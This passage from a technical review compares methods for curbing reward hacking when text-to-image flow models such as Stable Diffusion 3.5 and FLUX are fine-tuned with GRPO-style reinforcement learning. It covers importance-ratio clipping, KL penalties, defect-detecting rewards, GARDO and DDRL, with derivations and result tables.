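Wang, Li and colleagues also flipped 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random, and the GenEval score fell only from 70.53 to 70.12. But random errors partly cancel over many groups. A judge that consistently preferred dark pictures would bias every group in the same direction, and the test doesn't cover that.

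Comparing images in pairs also takes more requests and time than scoring them individually. For four prompts with eight images each, the pairwise judge needed 112 requests and 7 seconds per training step, compared with 32 requests and 3 seconds for ordinary scoring. With 16 images per prompt, it needed 480 requests and 22 seconds, compared with 64 requests and 5 seconds. Flow-GRPO's recommended 48 groups of 24 images would require 13,248 comparisons per round instead of 1,152 scores.

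### Why importance ratios fall below 1

Clipping limits the updates from good and bad images equally only if the importance ratios are spread evenly around 1, and *GRPO-Guard* found that they aren't.

The reason follows from the bell curves. Suppose an update moves the centre of a step by $d$ and the curve has width $\sigma$. The old model drew the next image at a distance $\sigma\varepsilon$ from the old centre, where $\varepsilon$ is standard random noise. Putting this into the formula for the importance ratio $\rho$ gives

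$$\log\rho = \frac{\lVert\sigma\varepsilon\rVert^2-\lVert\sigma\varepsilon-d\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\varepsilon\cdot d}{\sigma}-\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The noise term averages to zero, but the last term is negative whichever way the centre moves. The average of $\log\rho$ is therefore minus the KL divergence between the old and new steps. The old model's draws cluster around the old centre, so moving the centre in any direction makes a typical draw less likely under the new model.

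For a single pixel, the bias in $\log\rho$ is small compared with the noise. If the centre moves from 0.50 to 0.51 and the width is 0.10, $\log\rho$ averages −0.005 with a standard deviation of 0.1. But the models work on thousands of numbers at once, and the bias grows faster than the noise as the count rises. If 16,384 numbers each shift by a tenth of the width, the total averages −82 with a standard deviation of 12.8.

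*λ-Controlled GRPO* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) points out that practical Flow-GRPO code averages the log-likelihood over all these numbers instead of summing it. In the example, this turns −82 into −0.005 and 12.8 into 0.0008. Nearly every ratio is then close to 0.995, far below the lower limit of 0.9999, and practically none reaches 1.0001. The paper tested the formula on a tiny version of Stable Diffusion 3. At the last denoising step, the formula predicted an average $\log\rho$ of −0.0027, which matched the measured value. The measured standard deviation was about 0.0009, so a typical ratio was about three standard deviations below 1.

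*GRPO-Guard* measured how often clipping took effect in plain Flow-GRPO. No ratio exceeded the upper limit at any step, but many fell below the lower limit, nearly all of them at the last step. Clipping therefore limited some of the updates away from low-scoring images but none of the updates towards high-scoring ones. *GRPO-Guard* attributes reward hacking to these unrestrained positive updates.

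The spread of the ratios also varies from step to step, because the added noise narrows as the image takes shape. For the same change in velocity, $\log\rho$ spreads nine times as widely at $t = 0.1$, late in sampling, as at $t = 0.9$, early in sampling. Using one clip range for all steps therefore restricts the last steps strongly but restricts the early steps, which determine the layout, very little. This is consistent with the hacked models whose first estimates of the image already contain little besides the main subjects.

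### Ratio normalisation and gradient reweighting

The repair in *GRPO-Guard* adds the missing average back to the log-ratio, then multiplies by the width of the step:

$$\log\hat\rho = \sigma\left(\log\rho+\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \varepsilon\cdot d.$$

In the one-pixel example, a draw at 0.56 has a log-ratio of 0.055. Adding 0.005 and multiplying by 0.10 gives 0.006. The width cancels out, so one clip range suits every step better. High and low ratios also now hit the limits about equally often.

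A second change evens out how much each step contributes to the update. In plain Flow-GRPO, gradient size varied about twentyfold across steps and was largest where the noise was low. Normalising the ratio leaves a factor equal to the step length, which this change divides out. The variation fell to about 2.5-fold.

The table compares plain and repaired training, both without a KL penalty. The gold score averages three outside quality measures, scaled so that the reference model gets 1.

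| Generator and method | Training reward | Reward, plain | Reward, repaired | Gold score, plain | Gold score, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | Text in images | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Text in images | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

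The repair improved quality in every row while keeping the reward nearly the same. It recovered almost all the lost quality on text, but only about a third on GenEval with Stable Diffusion, the case closest to the standard example of reward hacking.

The plain and repaired runs on Stable Diffusion also used different learning rates, 0.0003 for plain Flow-GRPO and 0.0001 for the repaired version. A smaller learning rate can reduce drift on its own. It can't explain the whole difference, since both runs reached the same reward in the same number of steps, but the table doesn't separate its effect from that of the repair.

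In an ablation of the repair on the text reward, correcting the average alone slowed the decline in quality considerably. Also evening out the spread helped further, but the reward rose slightly more slowly. Weighting the steps differently, as in the variant TempFlow-GRPO, raised the reward much faster, but quality collapsed much earlier.

People then compared 100 pairs of images for each of the two tasks, GenEval and text, on image quality, match to the prompt and overall quality. *GRPO-Guard* reports that they clearly preferred the repaired version on image quality and overall quality. It does not report a clear preference on match to the prompt, which is unsurprising because both versions had reached about the same alignment score.

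The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* also tests the KL penalty on the text reward. The penalty slowed plain Flow-GRPO substantially. The repaired method learned faster, and its gold score was higher even when both methods used the penalty. There is no matching test on GenEval, where the repair helped Stable Diffusion least.

Wang, Priye and colleagues compared plain Flow-GRPO, ratio normalisation and their own method, which predicts the correction from the formula, on FLUX.1-dev with the GenEval reward. The scores were 0.6545, 0.6569 and 0.6538, too close to tell apart. The untrained model scores about the same, so these runs probably stopped long before reward hacking could set in.

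### One random draw as a measure of distance

*Flow-DPPO* objects to the ratio itself. The theory behind clipping requires a limit on how far the new model's distribution has moved from the old one's. One measure of that distance is the total variation, which is half the average of $|\rho - 1|$ over all possible draws:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\rho-1|\,\big].$$

Clipping depends on $|\rho - 1|$ for a single draw. In the one-pixel example, moving the centre from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a ratio of 1.06 for a draw at 0.56, exactly 1 for a draw at 0.505, and 0.94 for a draw at 0.44. The model has moved equally far in all three cases, but whether clipping takes effect depends on where the random draw landed.

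The log-ratio has an average of $-D_{\text{KL}}$, which is the bias, and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$, which is the noise. At a divergence of 0.5, the standard deviation is 1, enough to change the ratio by a factor of almost three. The noise is larger than the bias when the divergence for a whole step is below 2, and smaller when it is above 2. So *GRPO-Guard* and *Flow-DPPO* are describing the same formula, and which problem matters more depends on how far the model moves in each round.

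Neither problem is necessary, because the exact divergence is easy to calculate. It depends only on the two centres, which training has already computed. Flow-DPPO removes the clipping and multiplies each step's contribution by a mask:

$$M = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } D_{\text{KL}}>\delta \text{ and } A(\rho-1)>0,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\delta$ is a threshold. The mask blocks a step only if the model has already moved too far and the update would continue in the same direction. That happens when a good image's step has already become likelier, or a bad image's step less likely. Updates that bring the model back always go through.

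When *Flow-DPPO* removed this exception and blocked every step beyond the threshold, training collapsed because nothing could pull the model back. A loose threshold made training less stable, while a tight one slowed it at first but led to a slightly higher final score.

The mask still uses the noisy ratio to decide which way an update points. An appendix to *Flow-DPPO* derives the exact test, which compares $\log\rho$ with the divergence instead of with zero, but no experiment uses it. The result also casts doubt on the diagnosis in *GRPO-Guard* that unclipped positive updates are what damages the images, though the bias in the ratios is real. Suppose the centre has moved from 0.50 to 0.51 and a draw at 0.505 gave a good image. Reinforcing that image moves the centre back towards 0.505, closer to the old model. If the shift doesn't depend on the particular draw, this is true of more than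 half of all draws at any distance, and of nearly all once the bias dominates. Many of the positive updates that escape clipping would then move the centre back towards the old model.

### Does the mask reduce drift?

In the *Flow-DPPO* experiments, the masked version ended closer to the reference model than either alternative in every setting below. The figures are KL divergences in thousandths, and all settings use Flow-GRPO's sampler. "Four rewards" means GenEval 2, CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 together.

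| Generator and rewards | Flow-GRPO | GRPO-Guard | Flow-DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval 2 only | 2.34 | 2.05 | 1.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, four rewards | 3.81 | 3.33 | 2.49 |
| FLUX.2-klein, GenEval 2 only | 0.77 | 1.07 | 0.17 |
| FLUX.2-klein, GenEval 2 only, with guidance | 1.36 | 1.63 | 0.51 |
| FLUX.2-klein, four rewards | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.49 |

The one exception occurred with the lower-noise CPS sampler, when FLUX.2-klein was trained on GenEval 2 alone. The masked version drifted further than the clipped one (0.68 against 0.24), although it also scored higher on GenEval 2 (92.6 against 82.7).

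The same experiments tracked CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 on prompts unrelated to GenEval 2. On FLUX.2-klein, these scores rose at first under every method, then fell as training on GenEval 2 continued, though they fell less with the mask. The early rise may come partly from the network absorbing the benefit of guidance, since the main runs used no guidance. The table gives PickScore on the unrelated prompts at the end of training on GenEval 2 alone.

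| Generator | Before training | Flow-GRPO | GRPO-Guard | Flow-DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.99 | 19.33 | 19.94 | 20.45 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 20.05 | 20.84 | 18.45 | 21.27 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 21.91 | 21.85 | 21.03 | 21.60 |

Flow-DPPO did best on the first two generators, but on FLUX.1-dev, plain Flow-GRPO kept more of the original score. GRPO-Guard, which is meant to protect quality, did worse than plain Flow-GRPO on both FLUX models.

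The GenEval 2 results are similarly mixed. When Stable Diffusion trained on four rewards at once, Flow-DPPO scored 48.1, GRPO-Guard 47.8 and Flow-GRPO 39.9. On FLUX.2-klein with four rewards, Flow-DPPO led by more, scoring 57.7 against 49.0 for GRPO-Guard and 46.8 for Flow-GRPO. When Stable Diffusion trained on GenEval 2 alone, GRPO-Guard scored higher than both other methods.

The most direct evidence that the mask helps comes from training on each batch of images twice, because the limit matters more when a batch is used for more updates. With two passes per batch, the clipped methods' scores levelled off or fell, while Flow-DPPO's kept improving.

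### Whose settings, and which reward?

Each repair looks best in the paper that introduced it, perhaps partly because of the settings. *GRPO-Guard* used a learning rate of 0.0001 for its method on Stable Diffusion. *Flow-DPPO* ran every method at 0.0003 and gave GRPO-Guard a clip range twice as wide as the one *GRPO-Guard* used for GenEval. These settings may partly explain why GRPO-Guard did poorly on the FLUX models. A fair test would tune each method separately, then compare image quality at the same reward.

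Better limits on the update also don't change the reward. A picture of four giraffes in which two share a leg still gets the same score as a clean picture of four, so both get the same advantage even with the repaired clipping and the mask. *GRPO-Guard* acknowledges that its method can't remove hacking that comes from flaws in the reward model, and suggests larger reward models, which would make training slower and more expensive. Pref-GRPO is a partial exception because it uses a new judge, which might prefer the clean picture but has biases of its own.

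Both repairs to clipping still limit the model's movement only within each round. The mask allows less movement per round, which is probably why the total drift is smaller, but neither repair pulls the model back towards the reference model or rewards variety.

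## What works besides a uniform KL penalty?

A uniform KL penalty constrains the model on every image in training, including the good ones. Researchers have tried two kinds of alternative: rewards that fall when an image is damaged, and constraints that apply only where something looks wrong. Their tests rarely use the same generator, reward or quality measure, so most of the numbers below are comparisons between a method and its own baseline only.

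### A judge for deformities

Most existing rewards often fail to score a clean picture above a deformed one, so Hong and colleagues built a reward for that purpose, called ArtifactReward. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, with its weights unchanged. Only the question is tuned. The first version was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?", and an automatic procedure rewrote it over several rounds. In each round, a language model received images that the current question had misjudged, suggested reasons for the mistakes and wrote new versions. The procedure kept the versions whose answers best matched the labels on about 200 images. The reward is the share of probability that the model gives to "no":

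$$r = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

On the 202 pairs of clean and defective images, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161, the defective one higher in 39, and tied in 2. ImageReward, the best of the existing scorers, ranked 133 pairs correctly. For the handbag left of a toaster, a pair that neither alignment reward ranked correctly, ArtifactReward scored the clean image 0.79 and the defective one 0.44.

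Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of their earlier training rewards. The table shows GPT-4o's realism grades on WISE for the two sizes of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| Fine-tuned ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
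| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Realism rose in every case, and the match to the prompt did not get worse. With Grounding DINO, GPT-4o's prompt-consistency grade rose from 0.291 to 0.315 on the small model and stayed about the same on the large one. The aesthetic grade fell in some runs, mainly those that included HPS. For HPS alone on the small model, it fell from 0.612 to 0.547, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. With Grounding DINO on the small model, it rose.

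Hong and colleagues tested ArtifactReward only on Janus-Pro, not on a diffusion or flow model. It needs only finished images, so it should be easy to add to Flow-GRPO, but how much it would help is unknown. The judge also still ranks the defective image higher in about one pair in five, and training could exploit whatever those images have in common. One published version of the tuned question includes the instruction to "disregard any deliberate artistic styles", so the reward might not penalize a drift from photographs to cartoons.

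### Marking where the defect is

ArtifactReward gives a whole image one score, whereas *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lowers the reward only in the damaged part. For the paper, 112 annotators spent about 1,085 hours drawing boxes around defects in 30,096 generated images. Each box marks either an artifact, such as fused fingers, or a misalignment, such as three cats when the prompt asks for two. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then rated each defect's importance from 1 to 100. The team trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, to draw such boxes on new images.

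Finding defects is hard even for people. The team scored the boxes with F1, which balances missed defects against false alarms, and counted a match only if the boxes overlapped by at least half. On artifacts, the trained model scored 0.263 and a second group of annotators scored 0.278. But on images with no marked artifact, the model reported one 44% of the time, compared with 23% for those annotators.

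The method, BoxFlow-GRPO, starts from an ordinary score $R$ for the whole image and subtracts a penalty at each location $(h, w)$ of the compressed image that the generator works on:

$$R(h,w) = R - s\,\big(0.5\,W_{\text{art}}(h,w) + 0.05\,W_{\text{mis}}(h,w)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, and each $W$ is the importance, from 0 to 1, of the worst defect of that type covering the location. Misalignments get a tenth of the weight because their boxes cover about ten times the area on average. Each location then gets its own advantage by comparison with the same location in the group's other images.

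Suppose the four giraffe pictures again score 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.75, and the second has two giraffes sharing a leg. Normally, the first two images each get an advantage of +1. If the model marks the leg with an importance of 80, the rewards at that spot become 1, 0.95, 0.75 and 0.75, and the second image's advantage falls to +0.77. The update still reinforces the shared leg, but less strongly. An artifact can lower the reward by at most half a standard deviation, so the penalty reverses the update only for images that were already close to the group's average.

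Zhang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev for 500 steps, with UnifiedReward-2.0 as the ordinary score. Among other checks, they ran a detector of AI-generated pictures, which gives the probability that an image is real. Plain Flow-GRPO lowered that probability from 0.211 to 0.149, as the pictures drifted towards illustration and anime. BoxFlow-GRPO raised it to 0.228. HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, rose from 11.75 to 12.14, and DeQA stayed level at about 0.88.

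This evidence is encouraging but limited. UnifiedReward-2.0 already covers general appeal, so the experiment doesn't show what the boxes would do for a GenEval run. Of the three settings tried for the penalty weights, only this one improved all five measures, so a fresh test might give a slightly weaker result. The paper's human comparisons evaluate a separate use of the boxes, guiding an image editor.

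### The generator as its own judge

Kim and Cho, in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, do without an outside judge. Their method, SOLACE, takes a finished image, mixes fresh noise into it at several noise levels, and measures how accurately the generator can recover that noise. The reward is the average over noise levels of

$$S_t = -\log(\text{squared error at level } t),$$

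so a smaller error gives a higher reward. All the images in a group get the same noise, which keeps the comparison fair. The reasoning is that a model pretrained on real, captioned pictures should make smaller errors on images that look real and match the prompt.

Choi and colleagues used nearly the same error to estimate how likely a model is to produce an image. By that reading, SOLACE rewards images the model is already likely to produce, so it may well reduce variety. Kim and Cho's main evaluation doesn't measure variety.

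The reward is also easy to hack. When Kim and Cho trained on all the denoising steps, the model tended to collapse into blank or textureless images, because noise is trivial to recover from an empty picture. They avoided this by training only on the last 60% of the steps. They also kept a KL penalty with a strength of 0.04, the same as Flow-GRPO's, so SOLACE adds to the KL penalty more than it replaces it.

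SOLACE brought Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium close to the Large version, which has more than three times as many parameters, on GenEval, text and CLIPScore. Human-preference scores rose only modestly. The Large version scores about 0.71 on GenEval in Zheng and colleagues' measurements, well below the 0.95 that a detector reward achieves. SOLACE may be more useful after training on an outside reward. When Kim and Cho applied it to models that Flow-GRPO had already trained this way, GenEval, text and CLIPScore improved, and the score on the original reward fell slightly.

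### Mixing alignment with preference rewards

When training on one score damages what the others measure, an obvious response is to train on several. The best result of this kind comes from DiffusionNFT, which is not a policy-gradient method and uses no importance ratios or random draws along the sampling path. It converts each image's score into a number between 0 and 1, mixes fresh noise into the finished image, and repeats ordinary flow training, moving the predicted velocity towards high-scoring images and away from low-scoring ones.

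Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, text, and three learned scores (PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1). They began with 800 rounds on the learned scores, because the model makes poor images at first without guidance. They then alternated GenEval rounds with more rounds on the learned scores and finished with 100 rounds on text. Training used the learned scores throughout, and every reward had equal weight. The table compares the result with a run on GenEval alone. Neither run was trained on the scores in the last three columns.

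| Model | GenEval | Text | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 5.36 | 0.85 | 3.03 |
| DiffusionNFT, GenEval only | 0.98 | 0.36 | 5.33 | 0.68 | 2.91 |
| DiffusionNFT, five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 6.01 | 1.49 | 3.49 |

The mixed run scored 0.04 lower on GenEval but improved on everything else. The three outside scores are less independent than they look, though. Training DiffusionNFT on PickScore alone also raised ImageReward to 1.29 and the aesthetic score to 6.17, and training on PickScore led Flow-GRPO to draw nearly the same face for every seed. Zheng and colleagues report no measure of variety and no human ratings.

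Policy-gradient runs on mixed rewards have done less well. In the *Flow-DPPO* experiments, adding three general scores to GenEval 2 cut Stable Diffusion's gain by more than a third. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward learned to render text much more slowly than with their own method. Mixing HPS with Grounding DINO left Janus-Pro's colours over-saturated and its objects distorted. Hong and colleagues improved realism further by adding ArtifactReward to that mix.

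### Penalising only the suspicious images

GARDO, the method from He and colleagues, keeps the KL penalty but changes where it applies. Only images whose reward looks unreliable incur it. To find them, the method ranks each image against the others by the training reward and again by two outside scorers, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. With $w$ for the share of other images that an image beats, the measure of suspicion is

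$$U = w(\text{training reward}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[w(\text{aesthetic}) + w(\text{ImageReward})\big].$$

Suppose an image beats 18 of the 24 images on GenEval, 4 on the aesthetic score and 2 on ImageReward. Its suspicion is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. If it instead beats 16 on the aesthetic score and 20 on ImageReward, its suspicion is zero. At the start of training, only the top 10% of each group by suspicion, about two images in 24, receive the penalty. That share then rises or falls slowly with the average suspicion.

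GARDO's second change is to replace the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the divergence passes a small threshold, or after 100 gradient steps at the latest. This stops an outdated reference from holding the model back as it learns new skills. But it also removes the fixed starting point that distinguished the KL penalty from clipping. Over 2,000 steps the reference changes at least 20 times, and if the images have become slightly waxy by then, the penalty keeps the model close to the waxy version.

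The third change rewards variety directly. GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured on features from DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. A near-copy at a distance of 0.05 keeps 5% of its advantage, while an unusual image at 0.4 keeps 40%. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual.

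He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps and measured the other scores on DrawBench. The diversity column shows the average distance between images for the same prompt, apparently multiplied by 100. The plain KL run also did not divide advantages by their standard deviation.

| Training | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
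|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Plain KL penalty (0.01) | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety term | 0.95 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the unpenalised run on GenEval and avoided most of its damage. The aesthetic score and ImageReward are weak evidence for this, because GARDO used both to decide which images to penalise. On PickScore and HPSv3, which it didn't use this way, GARDO ended slightly below the reference model, and the plain penalty ended above it. The plain penalty reached only 0.81 on GenEval, but that run had not finished learning, since Liu and colleagues' penalised run reached 0.95 with longer training. GARDO's clearest advantage is therefore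 shorter training, and the table doesn't show which method leaves better images at the same reward.

The most striking result is that the trained model's images became more varied than those of the model it started from. This didn't happen with DiffusionNFT, where the diversity score fell from 21.84 to 11.78 without a penalty, to 13.70 with a plain KL penalty, and to 14.57 with GARDO, only slightly better than the plain penalty. GARDO did much better than the plain penalty on the other measures, with a GenEval score of 0.95 after 400 steps against 0.90 after 1,200, and an HPSv3 score of 12.17 against 10.04.

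A counting experiment shows the drawback of the fixed reference most directly. He and colleagues trained each model for 2,000 steps on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested it on prompts for ten and eleven, which the reference model almost never gets right.

| Training | Accuracy on the training task | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
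| KL penalty of 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| KL penalty of 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The weaker penalty scored much lower than no penalty on the training task but about the same on ten and eleven objects. GARDO's lead over both was larger for ten objects than for eleven.

Comparisons of such methods are fairer when one quantity is held fixed. *iADD* (2026) measures variety at a reward of 0.38, and reward at a fixed level of variety. A KL penalty in the style of *DPOK* reduced reward exploitation but did worse than the paper's own method, which has no KL term. As with nearly every comparison here, this result comes from the developers of the competing method.

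### Anchoring the model to real images

The KL penalty in Flow-GRPO charges the model for drawing what the reference model would rarely draw. It charges much less for ceasing to draw something. DDRL (data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning) reverses the comparison and uses real images in place of the reference model. As the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* gives it, the training loss is

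$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose half of real giraffe photographs show savannah and half show a zoo, and the reference model has learned the same split. Training then reduces the share of zoo pictures to 1%, and later to 0.01%.

| Share of zoo pictures | Flow-GRPO's direction, model against reference | DDRL's direction, data against model |
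|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

In the KL direction Flow-GRPO uses, the penalty levels off at 0.69, so it barely increases when a model that has nearly lost the zoo pictures loses them entirely. In DDRL's direction, the penalty grows without limit. Minimising it is the same as making real images as likely as possible. Ordinary diffusion training approximately does this, so in practice the term could amount to continued training on real captioned pictures alongside the reward.

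DDRL's term preserves variety better than it prevents new kinds of bad images. If a quarter of a model's output becomes deformed and the rest keeps its old proportions, the term is only $-\log 0.75 \approx 0.29$.

DDRL's tests were unusually large, with more than a million GPU-hours of experiments and 10,000 human evaluations, according to the survey. The survey's summary doesn't give DDRL's win rate or the methods it was compared with. The survey also describes GARDO's reference updates as a moving average, when the published algorithm copies the current model, so its account of DDRL may be imprecise in places too. The human evaluations would be valuable evidence if they included a comparison with the model before reward training, which other studies have rarely made.

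The same survey describes DiverseGRPO, which uses a stronger KL penalty in the early denoising steps and relaxes it later, the reverse of Flow-GRPO's weighting. It also clusters the images for each prompt by content and gives a bonus to those in small clusters. Variety rose by 13% to 18% at matched quality, according to the survey. The gain fits the inference that Flow-GRPO's penalty is too weak in the early steps to keep compositions varied.

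### When the judge is simply wrong

Almost all of these remedies add a measure of quality, realism or variety. They do much less about a good-looking image that gets a score it doesn't deserve. Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes and the model produces a fine, realistic image of three at a pond, but the detector boxes a reflection as the fourth. GenEval's checker gives the image full marks. ArtifactReward shouldn't penalise it, since nothing is deformed, and its preference scores will probably be high. DDRL's term doesn't discourage it, because it resembles real photographs. GARDO probably won't penalise it either, because the outside scorers also rank it highly. BoxFlow-GRPO might mark the wrong count as a misalignment, but the penalty is at most 0.05 of a standard deviation.

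A second scorer that counts objects differently would help more. GARDO could include one, because it already compares the training reward with other scorers to decide which images are suspect. If a vision-language model supplied the reward, an object detector could be one of those other scorers. The image of eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas" would then score well with the vision-language model and badly with the detector, so the penalty would apply. This is untested, because GARDO tries only the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward in that role. The penalty would also miss any mistake that both scorers make.

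| Remedy | What it constrains | Evidence | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | Deformed objects | Realism up for every reward, on Janus-Pro only | About 200 labelled images; a 7B judge on every image | Variety, unrequested style, wrong counts |
| BoxFlow-GRPO | Defects, at their location | FLUX.1-dev: all five outside measures level or up | About 1,085 hours of annotation; a 4B model on every image | False alarms; wrong counts barely matter |
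| SOLACE | Images the generator finds unlikely | Moderate gains on GenEval and text | Extra network passes; still needs the KL penalty | Blank images if every step trains; probably variety |
| DiffusionNFT with five rewards | General appeal and text, alongside GenEval | GenEval 0.94, with three outside scores up | Five scorers and a staged schedule | Faults that no reward measures; variety unmeasured |
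| GARDO | High reward with low outside scores; near-copies | GenEval 0.95 in 2,000 steps, with little loss of quality | Two extra scorers and DINOv3 | Slow drift, as the reference moves; errors the outside scorers share |
| DDRL | Loss of what real images contain | 10,000 human evaluations, known second-hand | Real training images | New kinds of bad picture; wrong counts in natural scenes |
| DiverseGRPO | Early changes to the layout | Variety up 13% to 18%, known second-hand | Clustering each group | Faults in texture and detail; wrong counts |
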